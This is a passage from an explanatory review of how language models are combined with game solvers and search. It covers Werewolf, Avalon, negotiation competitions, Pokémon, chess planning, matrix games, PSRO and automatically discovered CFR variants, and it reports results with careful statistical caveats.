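2. **Group.** An *embedding* model converts each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts each role's statements into a fixed number of groups.
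3. **Solve.** Each group counts as one move. The night actions and votes already come from short lists, so the whole game now has a finite set of moves. CFR, with neural networks to estimate the regrets, learns how often each role should use each group.
4. **Fine-tune.** The language model learns to prefer drafts from the groups that CFR favored. (The paper calls these the groups with *lower* regret, which under its own formula would be the worse ones. This is probably a slip.)
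5. **Repeat.** The fine-tuned model plays again, producing new kinds of statement and therefore new groups.

The groups changed in sensible ways. In the first round, the Werewolves had a group of statements that gave away the speaker's own role. By the later rounds that group had disappeared, and there were new groups for inventing a Seer's findings and for steering suspicion away from a partner. The Seer began asking the Villagers to vote together against a suspect.

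Xu and colleagues then had the agent from each round play 100 games per side against the agent from round three:

| Training round | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as Village | Roles guessed correctly as Werewolves | Roles guessed correctly as Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 74% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 83% | 73% |

Each additional round raised the agent's win rate by about 10 percentage points as the Werewolves and 4 or 5 as the Village. The Village figures are low because this version of the game favors the Werewolves, who win 73% of the time when both sides use the final agent.

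The most relevant comparison is with the paper's "Cicero-like" agent, which chose from a fixed menu of 13 moves such as "claim to be the Seer". It won 66% of games as the Werewolves and 21% as the Village, while the final agent won 73% and 27% against the same opponent. Luck typically shifts a win rate by 4 or 5 points in 100 games, so this is weak evidence that learned categories work better than a handwritten menu. The evidence that training with a solver works better than prompting alone is somewhat stronger, since the two prompted agents won 58% and 60% as the Werewolves and 16% as the Village.

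Fine-tuning also seems to help, though the difference could again be luck. A version that used CFR's choices after one round, but showed the language model examples from the chosen group instead of fine-tuning it, won 63% of its games as Werewolves, compared with 70% with fine-tuning.

Grouping statements, like grouping poker hands, can hide differences that matter. False Seer reports about two different players could easily end up in one group, although it matters a great deal whom the speaker accuses. In poker, researchers can measure how much a grouping weakens a strategy by testing the strategy in a small game without the grouping. Nobody can do this for free conversation because the full game has no list of moves for a solver to work with.

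Xu and colleagues also go too far in calling the learned strategies near-optimal, since CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a seven-player game. All the opponents were programs, so it is not known how well the agent would play against people.

### Computed beliefs in Avalon

In Avalon, another hidden-role game, the rules already limit the decisive moves to a small set. Players propose a party for a quest and vote on it, and the party's members secretly make the quest succeed or fail. Good needs three successes, and Evil needs three failures. Players talk mainly to work out, or conceal, who is Evil, so an agent can treat a statement as evidence about roles rather than as a move.

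Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built an agent of this kind, called GRAIL. They motivate it with a puzzle in which two of five players are Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob failed, and so did a quest by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two Evil players, so Eve, who was in neither, must be Good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to deduce this. One reply gave every player a 50% chance of being Evil.

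GRAIL leaves such deductions to a *factor graph*, a network that links uncertain facts through rules and probabilities. One rule fixes the number of Evil players at two. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 human games with the chat removed, estimates how likely each player is to be Evil from the parties, votes and results so far.

The language model reads the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL turns this into a starting probability that the player is Evil, slightly above or below 50%, with larger adjustments later in the game. In the puzzle, suppose the chat raises Alice's starting probability to 60% and leaves everyone else's at 50%. Exactly one of Alice and Bob is Evil, so Alice ends up at 60% and Bob at 40%. Carol and Dave stay at 50%, and Eve stays at zero however suspicious she sounds.

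GRAIL approves a party only if it estimates that every member is more likely Good than Evil. The language model receives the same beliefs and uses them to write messages. No part of the system computes an equilibrium.

In the human study, three copies of GRAIL and one person played the Good side against two people playing Evil. The participants didn't know that any of the players were programs. GRAIL's side won 67% of 15 games. When OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini replaced the three copies of GRAIL, its side won 27% of 15 games. The difference is large, but with so few games it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL also judged proposed parties more accurately than the human players did, and participants rated its comments as more helpful than those of their human teammates.

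This is the best evidence so far of a hybrid beating people in a conversational game, but the participants were novices. No games had an all-human Good side, so we can't tell whether people in the same seats would have won fewer than 67%. GRAIL also didn't clearly beat every language model playing alone. In games between programs, its side won 75% on average and the full-size DeepSeek-R1's side won 71%, based on 20 games against each opponent. GRAIL's main advantage over DeepSeek-R1 was that it generated less than a tenth as much text.

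Reducing a whole discussion to "higher", "lower" or "same" may hurt GRAIL's play only slightly in this game. With a small 8-billion-parameter model, GRAIL still won 75% of its games against other programs when it ignored the chat. The chat changed its beliefs more in games against people, who were also better at hiding their roles.

The approach is much better suited to interpreting statements than to choosing them. GRAIL plays only the Good side, in a version of the game without the special roles that require concealment. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively and tends to repeat itself. An Evil player has to choose statements for their effect on what others believe, which brings back the problem of listing the possible statements.

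*Revac* (Arya and Anish, 2026) describes a related agent for Mafia, which is essentially the same game as Werewolf. The agent keeps a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused or defended whom, and it adjusts the tone of its messages. It won its track of the MindGames Arena competition, but the win doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

### Negotiation with a solver in the loop

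Negotiations over a price have an obvious formal part, because an offer is a number. A solver can set the number and leave the rest of the message to a language model. The GLEE Competition (2026) put this design to a large test in August 2026, with programs and people playing three kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with every round.
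- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller with private valuations exchange price offers.
- In persuasion, a seller who knows the quality of a product tries to get a buyer to purchase it, over many rounds.

Each game has a textbook solution. In bargaining with no deadline, let δ be what a unit of money is worth to a player one round later, as a fraction of its present value. The equilibrium share for the player making the offer is

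$$x^*=\frac{1-\delta_{\text{other}}}{1-\delta_{\text{own}}\,\delta_{\text{other}}}$$

If the proposer loses 5% per round and the other player loses 20%, the proposer should demand 0.2/0.24, or 83%. The other player should accept the remaining 17%, because they would not get more by waiting.

The programs in the competition usually would not. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, estimated from their agent's games that a typical automated opponent in this position held out for 28 to 32%. The comparison is rough, since those games had a known deadline. Their agent used equilibrium calculations to decide which offers to accept but based its demands largely on what other players had obtained in the same situation. It made no calls to a language model, used templates for its messages, and placed 26th of 71 ranked accounts.

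Srivastava and Aqlan then replayed thousands of recorded bargaining games with different strategies. Playing only the equilibrium strategy lowered the score by about 2,000 rating points (25 percentile points), while always insisting on an even split lowered it by only about 1,100. Most of the loss depends on their model of how opponents would have responded to offers they never received, and a similar replay overstated the effect of another change by about a factor of two. But in replays where the records determined every response, equilibrium play still lowered the score by 418 to 678 points.

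This problem is more basic than having several equilibria, since the formula gave a single answer and the opponents did not play it. Equilibrium calculations need to be combined with evidence about how people and programs behave, as Cicero did with its model of human play. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed strategy can be far too cautious in repeated negotiations, so its method simulates the particular opponent during play.

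The evidence on how best to model opponents is mixed. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) reports randomized trials in which learned pricing helped in negotiation but a refined bargaining model did not. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more detailed description of the opponent's behavior. Scores rose by 2 to 6 percentile points, but all three results were consistent with no effect.

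A formal model of persuasion can miss parts of a conversation. The textbook solution reduces the seller's talk to two moves, recommending the product or not. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, the price is 1, and a third of the products are good. The seller should recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. A recommended product is then good half the time, so its average value to the buyer is 1, just enough to justify the price.

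The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* began with this rule, which assumes that the buyer considers each round separately. But the real buyers remembered earlier rounds. One discovered bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game, which cost the agent more than the bluff had earned. A solver could account for this if the formal game covered all the rounds and included the buyer's trust.

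Purchases in the persuasion game also varied with the wording. Buyers purchased a product 68% of the time when the agent recommended it in terms of loyalty, compared with 50% when it appealed to care for others. In negotiation, opponents accepted 3 to 5% of offers whatever the framing. The agent chose its framings based on earlier success, so these figures don't prove that the words caused the purchases. They are consistent with how the games work, since a buyer relies mainly on the seller's message to judge quality, while a negotiator can judge a price directly.

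The winning entry also relied very little on language during play. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, had GPT-5.5 revise the agent's code between games, and this code made nearly all the decisions. Early versions could consult a language model during a game, but its answers matched the code's decision in all but one case, and most calls failed or took seconds, so later versions dropped it. The competition gave agents little reason to use language, because they had only one number to settle in each bargaining or negotiation game. As Fu and colleagues note, agents also earned nothing extra for deals that left both sides better off.

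Specialised programs have the same advantage in a simulated freight market where offers consist only of prices. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open language models of up to 72 billion parameters in this market. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs and won none. One model did badly mainly because it kept running out of time, and none was a leading model of 2026.

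Negotiations over several issues are a better test of conversation, because each side can give up something it values little for something it values more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The models correctly identified the other side's priorities but didn't use them to get better deals. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side knew. Making the models state what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

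The car sale suits a solver because a deal's value to each side is a weighted sum of its terms. Once the language model has inferred the other side's priorities, a simple program could find the trades that benefit both sides. Cosentino and colleagues did not test this combination.

Stronger models may not need a solver's help. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 negotiated job offers with students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course and been coached for this type of task. Across 40 negotiations, the students captured 53.8% of the value and GPT-5 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 had no solver and is now an old model. This result makes a solver look less necessary for matching trained students, but it doesn't show that a model alone can outperform the best human negotiators.

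## Whether search works better outside the model or inside it

Most of the hybrids described so far leave the search to a separate program. A language model could instead do the search itself by writing out possible moves and replies before it chooses. If training can teach models to do this well, the separate planner is only a convenience. Otherwise, hybrids will keep an advantage in games where long calculation helps.

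### Language models as parts of an outside search

*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) puts a general language model inside a minimax search for Pokémon battles. Each player brings six creatures and has one in play at a time. Every turn, each player either attacks or switches to another creature, and the battle ends when one side has no creatures left that can fight. Players learn the details of the other team only as the battle goes on. With more than 1,000 species to choose from, the first turn alone has an estimated 10<sup>354</sup> possible states, so searching every possibility is infeasible.

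GPT-4o makes the search manageable by proposing a few sensible moves, predicting the opponent's likely replies, and scoring the positions where the search stops. Ordinary code calculates the damage from each attack and estimates the opponent's hidden statistics from records of past battles. The program then picks the move whose worst predicted outcome is best.

PokéChamp won 84% of its battles against Abyssal, a bot that follows hand-written rules. PokéLLMon, an earlier agent that used the same GPT-4o without a search tree, won 40%. A third program, which used only the damage calculation to look one turn ahead, won 44%. Combining the language model with the damage calculation therefore worked much better than using either alone. Each pairing played at least 25 battles, so luck is unlikely to explain the 44-point gap between PokéChamp and PokéLLMon.

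The tree search is only partly responsible for PokéChamp's results. PokéChamp's prompts also state how many turns each attack would need to knock out the opposing creature, and PokéChamp always considers the switch Abyssal would make. In one-on-one battles, where nobody can switch, PokéChamp won 86% and PokéLLMon 76%, and Karten and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the damage calculation.

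PokéChamp lost about a third of its games against people on a public website by running out of time. Each player had 150 seconds for the whole battle, plus up to 15 seconds per turn. It won 76% of the remaining games, or about half of all its games. Karten and colleagues estimate that without the timeouts its rating would be 1300–1500, in the top 10–30% of players. That is good play for a general model with no Pokémon training, but well short of superhuman. A faster version, in which the model could skip the search and use the one-turn calculation, did no better and was rated between 1150 and 1310. Karten and colleagues suspect that popular tactics had changed since the model's training data was collected.

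*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) had already avoided most of these slow calls by having the language model write a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. MCTS uses this program to evaluate many positions without calling the model during the search. After games of self-play, the system finds the positions where the program's estimate was furthest from the result and prompts the model for improvements. A second search chooses which versions of the program and which ideas for improving it to develop further, using much the same rule that MCTS uses to choose between moves.

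### One chess model, searched in two ways

PokéChamp and *Strategist* show that an outside search can help a language model, but they don't compare it with search inside the model. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tests both on the same model. The Google DeepMind team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. The model has the same design as Gemini but was trained only on game records.

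The model receives a position as text, with one token for each square. If the text also includes a move, the model writes out the position that results. In the same call, it then lists the legal moves, gives each one a probability of winning, and names the best.

The chess evaluations came from Stockfish, which analysed most training positions for one second and some for 15. Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team converted a score c into a percentage:

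$$\text{chance of winning}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

Being a pawn ahead (c = 100) gives a 59% chance of winning. The model predicts which of 64 ranges this percentage falls in, and the average of its predictions is the move's value. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions and 54 billion move values.

#### Search from outside

For the outside search, the team ran MCTS around the model. At each new position, the planner asks the model for the legal moves and their values, then divides its attention according to

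$$P(a)=0.95\,\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(b)/\tau}}+\frac{0.05}{L}$$

where Q(a) is the value of move a, the sum covers the five best moves, and L is the number of legal moves. Moves outside the top five get only the last term. With τ at 0.1, the setting that worked best, the first term gives a move 1.65 times as much weight as one with a winning chance five percentage points lower.

This planner relies on the model to predict each new position, whereas AlphaZero's uses programmed rules. In Hex, however, the model had too little training at this, so an ordinary game program computed the positions instead.

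| Simulations per move | Chess rating | Average seconds per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 |

Each doubling of the search added roughly 50 rating points. In the tournament behind these ratings, the version with 2,000 simulations would be expected to score about 88% against the version with none. Stockfish, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474 at its highest level and 3191 one level below.

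Schultz and colleagues describe the results as grandmaster level but warn that the ratings are inexact. They note that the ratings are based on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and that a program that needs 12 minutes for a move could not play at that speed. The improvement from search is more certain than the absolute level. Search also helped in the other three games. In Connect Four and Hex, however, the players that searched also used a better way of reading the model's predictions, which was worth about 50 points in chess.

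The model had most of its playing strength without search. It was rated 2923 on its own because it had learned to predict the results of Stockfish's searches, while a basic MCTS player with random playouts and 100 simulations was rated 805.

#### Search written out as text

For the inside search, the team trained the same model further on search trees written out as text. The prompt gives a position, the *breadth* (how many moves to consider at each position), and the *depth* (how many moves ahead to look). The model lists the leading moves, writes out the position after the first, evaluates the replies, and continues down that branch before starting the next. It then carries the values back up the tree and chooses a move, all in a single response.

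In one chess position, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out its top three candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, so it had learned the procedure reliably.

The inside search also became stronger with a larger budget. Schultz and colleagues plot its chess ratings without listing the values, and the ratings rise with the length of the text. The largest tree they tested had a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, or 20 positions after the starting one. The smallest outside search ran 100 simulations. MCTS can also look further down a promising line, while the written tree has a fixed shape.

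The experiment therefore shows that both kinds of search work, but not which is better for the same amount of computing. The scoring also differed. When testing search inside the model, the team stopped a game once either side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

### Cost and lost positions

Memory is one reason to expect outside search to keep its lead on long calculations. A tree with a breadth of 5 and a depth of 3 has 155 positions after the first, and Schultz and colleagues left trees of this size out of the training data because the text would not fit. An outside planner keeps its tree in computer memory and shows the model one position at a time. Writing out 2,000 chess positions would take at least 128,000 tokens for the squares alone. Many current models could hold that much text, but they would have to generate it for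 every move.

An outside search can also send several positions to the model at once, while a model searching on its own has to write its tree one token at a time. Schultz and colleagues sent 16 positions at a time. But batching makes the planner choose some positions before it has the results for others, and the planner always played better with smaller batches.

However, the outside search was slow, examining fewer than three positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. The inside search needs only one call to the model, which makes it attractive when a shallow search is enough.

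Both methods also depend on the model keeping track of the board. In positions from chess puzzles, the model's accuracy in writing the new position was 1.000 to three decimal places, and 99.9% of its chosen moves were legal. In random arrangements of pieces that would never occur in a real game, 99.6% of the new positions were correct. At that rate, a line of ten moves would contain an error about 4% of the time. The planner throws out responses in the wrong format but can't detect a wrong position in the correct format. Such an error affects only one decision, though, because the next search starts from the real board.

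General models without this training are much less reliable. Lehrach and colleagues report that models often make illegal moves when simply asked what to play, and GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of poker hands. If a model made errors in 2% of the positions it wrote out, about a third of its 20-position search trees would contain at least one error.

Current models may do better in chess, but a short program that follows the rules never makes such mistakes. Even if a model chooses well what to search, there is a good case for letting code keep track of the pieces. This gives the model some outside help, but much less than a full solver provides.

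### Training a model to solve games

Chess players can see the whole board, so a good chess program never needs to randomise. In games where both players choose at once, a model has to calculate a mixed strategy, which is a different task from searching a tree. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this to the open model Qwen3.5-9B in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*.

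The model received a table of random payoffs for a two-player zero-sum game and had to write the probabilities with which each player should choose each action. If A is the table and p and q are the two players' strategies, the score is

$$E=\frac{\max_i (Aq)_i-\min_j (p^{\top}A)_j}{2(\max A-\min A)}$$

The top line adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and the bottom line adjusts for the size of the payoffs. An answer counted as a success if E was below 0.10. This standard is fairly lenient. In rock-paper-scissors, an answer in which both players throw rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each scores 0.05 and passes.

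Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered textbook games perfectly but succeeded on only 18% of random games with three actions per player (3 × 3) and 2% of 5 × 5 games. It had apparently memorised the answers to famous games without learning how to compute them. Giving it three worked examples cut its success on 2 × 2 games from 34% to 10%.

Nie and colleagues then trained two versions of the model, using only 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games. They trained one to imitate a solver's answers and rewarded the other for lowering E, without showing it any answers. The table gives each version's average success over three training runs.

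| Model | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best of four answers | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Trained on solver answers, best of four | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on solver answers, first answer | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained on the reward, best of four | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Trained on the reward, first answer | 50% | 21% | 7% |

The first-answer rows matter more in practice. Picking the best of four answers requires a program that can check them, and a program with the payoffs needed to do that could solve the game itself. The solver was right every time at every size.

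Still, both versions improved on games larger than any they had trained on, so they had learned more than a list of answers. The second method has the advantage that nobody needs to solve the games first. In theory, it also gives a steadier training signal. A solver's answer can change completely when the payoffs barely change, whereas the numerator of the score for a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff. In practice, the method's success rate on 5 × 5 games varied from 14% to 58% between runs.

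#### Small games inside large tables

With 12 actions per player, both versions almost always failed. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding *dominated* actions. A dominated action does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, at least after the opponent's own bad options have been ruled out. The large game therefore has the same answer as the small one.

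The model trained on solver answers succeeded on 95% of these games, and on 97% when the table grew to 20 × 20. It succeeded on 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games, where no rows or columns had been made irrelevant. It also failed when random numbers surrounded the small game, so it wasn't just recognising a familiar block in the corner. Evidently the model could cross out bad actions in a large table and solve what was left, but it could not compare 12 serious options.

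Part of the trouble was getting the model to write its answer in a usable format. Training on games of up to 5 × 5 raised success on 7 × 7 games to 62%, but the trained model never produced a usable list of 12 probabilities. Nie and colleagues also trained it to write intermediate steps first, which mostly fixed the format but did not improve the calculation. On 12 × 12 games, 93% of its answers were usable, but only 4% were good.

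These training runs were short and changed less than 1% of the model's parameters, so they don't show that larger models or fuller training would fail. *GENSTRAT* found that one recent general model played about as well as the equilibrium in a set of small games. But a 12 × 12 table is trivial for a conventional solver, so a trained language model that fails on one is not yet ready to replace the solver.

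### Learning to mix

Search outside the model does not guarantee good randomisation either. PokéChamp always plays the single move with the best worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, that rule gives each throw a value of −1, because each loses to another, even though a random mix averages zero. The same problem arises in Pokémon because both players choose their moves at the same time.

In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp noticed that it switched creatures too often and adjusted their play to exploit this. Karten and colleagues recommend keeping such programs anonymous so that tests measure their performance accurately. Anonymity makes sense for estimating a rating against strangers, but a program isn't superhuman if it plays well only when opponents don't recognise it.

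*Strategist* did better in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Ten people took part in 30 games, with one person and five copies of the agent in each. The agent won about as often as the people did and varied its actions more, which made its role harder to guess. Thirty games are too few to compare the win rates closely.

In *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), a program builds a mixed strategy from a language model's suggestions. Llama-2-70B, a general model from 2023, was poor at building one on its own. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their troops among battlefields and try to win more battlefields than their opponent. Llama spread its choices over all 45 possible divisions but favored weak ones. Its two most frequent choices left two battlefields empty, so they could at best draw.

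The program therefore asked Llama for replies to strategies from earlier rounds and tested the replies in simulated games. Kempinski and colleagues tried three rules for deciding what the model should reply to. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in Colonel Blotto, a tennis game and an auction. In the tennis game, two coaches each decide the order in which their four players compete. In the auction, everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. The payoffs differ between games, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

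| What the model replies to | Colonel Blotto | Tennis coaches | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest strategy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| A mix of all earlier strategies | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| An equilibrium among the strategies found so far | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

When the program replied only to the latest strategy, it cycled, like a player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. The other two rules keep a record of earlier strategies, which prevents most of the cycling, though neither rule was best in every game. Regret matching solves the cycling problem by averaging over all its rounds.

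All of this happened outside the model, without changing Llama's parameters. Kempinski and colleagues suggest using the program's results as training data, so that a future model could choose well without the loop. They did not test this. Nie and colleagues' results suggest it would be easier for small games than for large ones.

### From specialists to general models

In these experiments, the models that searched best internally were specialized. Schultz and colleagues' model plays four board games and can't hold a conversation. They see no fundamental obstacle to training it on ordinary text as well, but they did not try this, and they leave open how to score positions in a conversation. Nie and colleagues started with a general model but trained it on one kind of puzzle. Neither experiment shows that a model trained to search in one game will search well in another, as a general AI would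 need to.

PokéChamp, *Strategist* and *Game of Thoughts* used general models without training them for the game, so their methods should be easier to apply to new games, though PokéChamp still needed a Pokémon simulator and statistics from past battles. The models they used are old, and a current model might gain less from an outside search because it already works out more in its own reasoning. GPT-5.4's poker losses fell by more than two-thirds when it could reason at length, without any planner. That is the best sign that general models can learn a useful way to search internally, although a long chain of reasoning may not resemble a systematic search of moves and replies.

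Wei and colleagues point out that an outside search improves one decision and leaves the model unchanged, while training on search results changes the model for every later task. Reusing the skill after training takes little compute, but learning new tasks one after another can make a model forget old ones.

Training search into a model moves the need for a planner to an earlier stage rather than removing it. Schultz and colleagues' model learned from billions of positions that Stockfish had analysed, and the more successful of Nie and colleagues' two methods learned from a solver. A newly invented game has no engine like Stockfish, so someone would have to either obtain correct rules and run an outside search to produce training examples, as AlphaZero did by playing itself, or find a reward that works without such examples. Nie and colleagues' second method is an early attempt at the latter,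 with erratic results.

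## Whether language models can write the strategies and solving methods themselves

A language model that learns to search stores the skill in its parameters. Without any change to its parameters, a model could also write a separate program to play the game, or an improved version of a solver such as CFR. This is harder than writing a game's rules as code and leaving a standard planner to choose the moves. If a general model could write such programs whenever it needed them, the distinction between hybrid and general systems would matter much less, because the general system would supply its own solver.

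Language models have written programs that play small games well, and variants of CFR that beat the published ones in most of the games tested. In each case, people designed the process that produced them.

### How PSRO builds a strategy

Much of this work relies on *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Gemp and colleagues used to add new tones to a negotiator's menu. PSRO starts with a small collection of complete strategies and repeats four steps:

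1. Play every strategy against every other and put the average results in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game of its own, which gives a probability for using each strategy.
3. Find a best response to that mix.
4. Add the response to the collection and start again.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the collection holds only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of a table with those two strategies is to use only paper, and the best response to that is "always scissors". Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium uses each a third of the time. No new strategy can gain against that mix, so PSRO stops.

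The table stays small even when the game is huge, but the result depends on step 3, the search for a best response. If that search misses a strong reply, PSRO can settle on a mix of strategies that a better opponent would exploit. Researchers usually do step 3 by training a neural network, which can take millions or billions of games and produces a strategy that people can't read.

### Strategies as readable programs

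In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro do step 3 by writing a Python program. The prompt contains the rules, the required format and either the source code of the opponents in the current mix or a summary of what they do. The team ran 20 rounds and compared three ways of obtaining each response. In the first, Gemini wrote the program in one attempt. In the second, it could rewrite the program up to ten times if the program lost to the mix. The third used AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps a large pool of programs, has a language model alter the promising ones and favors the versions that score well.

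One test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. The opponents were 43 programs that people had written for international competitions. To do better than break even, a player has to spot patterns in the opponent's play, but responding to them risks creating patterns in its own.

| Player | Average lead over 1,000 throws | Loss to its toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's programs, one attempt | 130 | 67 |
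| Gemini's programs, rewritten after losing | 160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve's programs | 51 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), choosing every throw | 193 | 67 |
| ContRM, a regret-minimizing program | 165 | 16 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |

Hennes and colleagues stress that all their versions beat PSRO with neural networks, but that is a weak baseline, since the neural networks did much worse than random throws would have. ContRM's average lead was about the same as that of the best set of written programs, and its worst loss was smaller. The stronger argument for written programs is that they run without a language model once finished, whereas Gemma 3 has to run 1,000 times per match.

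When Gemini wrote programs without any information about the opponents, the average lead was still 135, but the worst loss rose to 614. When it had this information, Gemini did better with summaries than with source code in a single attempt, but better with source code when it could rewrite its programs repeatedly.

The best single program averaged a lead of 238, which would have put it between second and third place in the competition. It runs 32 predictors at once, each using a different method to guess the opponent's next throw, and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent success. A predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. The program also estimates what the opponent predicts it will throw. The competition's winners were also large collections of predictors, though, and descriptions of them may well have been in Gemini's training data. Hennes and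 colleagues also chose this program after seeing its results against the same 43 opponents, so the 238 somewhat overstates how well it plays.

#### Leduc poker

In the other test, the programs played 100 hands of Leduc at a time against three opponents: one that always calls, one that always folds when it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. The program with the best average keeps a record of how often the opponent folds and uses it to value a raise. In simplified form, the calculation is

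$$\text{value}=fP+(1-f)\,\bigl[eP-(1-2e)\,b\bigr]$$

where f is the chance that the opponent folds, P is the pot, b is the size of the raise, and e is the chance of winning if the opponent calls. Suppose the pot is 4, the raise is 2 and the hand will win 20% of the time. Against an opponent who never folds, the raise is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the program does not bluff. Against one who always folds, it is worth 4 whatever the cards are.

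AlphaEvolve's programs won an average of 49.3 chips per match, compared with 39.8 for the CFR+ strategy. When they played CFR+ directly, they lost only 4.4 chips per match. Their whole advantage came from the opponent that always calls, against which they won 110 chips and CFR+ won 62. They won less than CFR+ did against the opponent that always folds.

This is good evidence that a language model can write a program that adapts to a weak opponent, which an equilibrium strategy doesn't do, but weak evidence that the programs are safe against a strong one. Like GTO Wizard AI, the CFR+ strategy never adapts, so it can't exploit a program's habits. An opponent could fold small pots for a while so that the program learns to bluff, then start calling, but Hennes and colleagues did not include an opponent like that.

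The programs in both games consist of predictions, rules of thumb and calculations of expected value. The equilibrium comes from the human-written PSRO loop around them.

#### Checkers and games with shared interests

*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) used much the same scheme for checkers, with a small, old model, CodeLlama-7B. In each of five rounds, the model received the full code of the programs in the current mix and wrote several programs to counter it, and the best one joined the collection. The collection grew from three programs to eight. Across 20 runs, the equilibrium used the original three only about a quarter of the time, less than the 37.5% (three of eight) expected if the new programs were no better.

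The programs improved, but Bachrach and colleagues compared them only with one another, so they could have improved steadily by that standard and still played badly. The model also could not learn from a failed attempt within a round, which Hennes and colleagues' results suggest is a serious handicap.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to mixed-motive games. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program after seeing how a group of players did with it. All the players run the same program, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be among strangers, whose programs might follow different conventions.

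### Searching for better versions of CFR

A better solver would be more useful than a better player of one game, because it could be applied to many. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for one. They started from CFR+ and let Gemini rewrite three parts of it:

- how the program adds new regrets to the running totals;
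- how it turns the totals into the next strategy;
- how it averages the strategies into the final answer.

The rest of the solver stayed fixed. AlphaEvolve ran each candidate for 1,000 iterations on four small games (three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc, and versions of liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel) and scored it by the exploitability of the result. It then made further changes to the good candidates. The team tested the best candidate on 14 games not used in the search.

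The winner, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than all seven existing variants in 15 of the 18 games, so it must have beaten them all in at least 11 of the 14 new ones.

#### What the search found

VAD-CFR was complicated, so the researchers removed its parts one at a time to see which ones mattered. Three did, and they built a simpler solver, WOP-CFR, from those alone. If r<sup>t</sup> is the regret from round t and R<sup>t</sup> the running total, WOP-CFR updates the total by

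$$R^{t}(I,a)=d\,R^{t-1}(I,a)+r^{t}(I,a),\qquad d=\frac{t^{k}}{t^{k}+1}$$

with k = 1.5 when the old total is positive and k = −0.1 when it is negative. At round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value and a negative one keeps 39%. A total of −8 shrinks to about −0.07 within five rounds if nothing is added to it, so an action that did badly early on soon gets another chance.

The next strategy is

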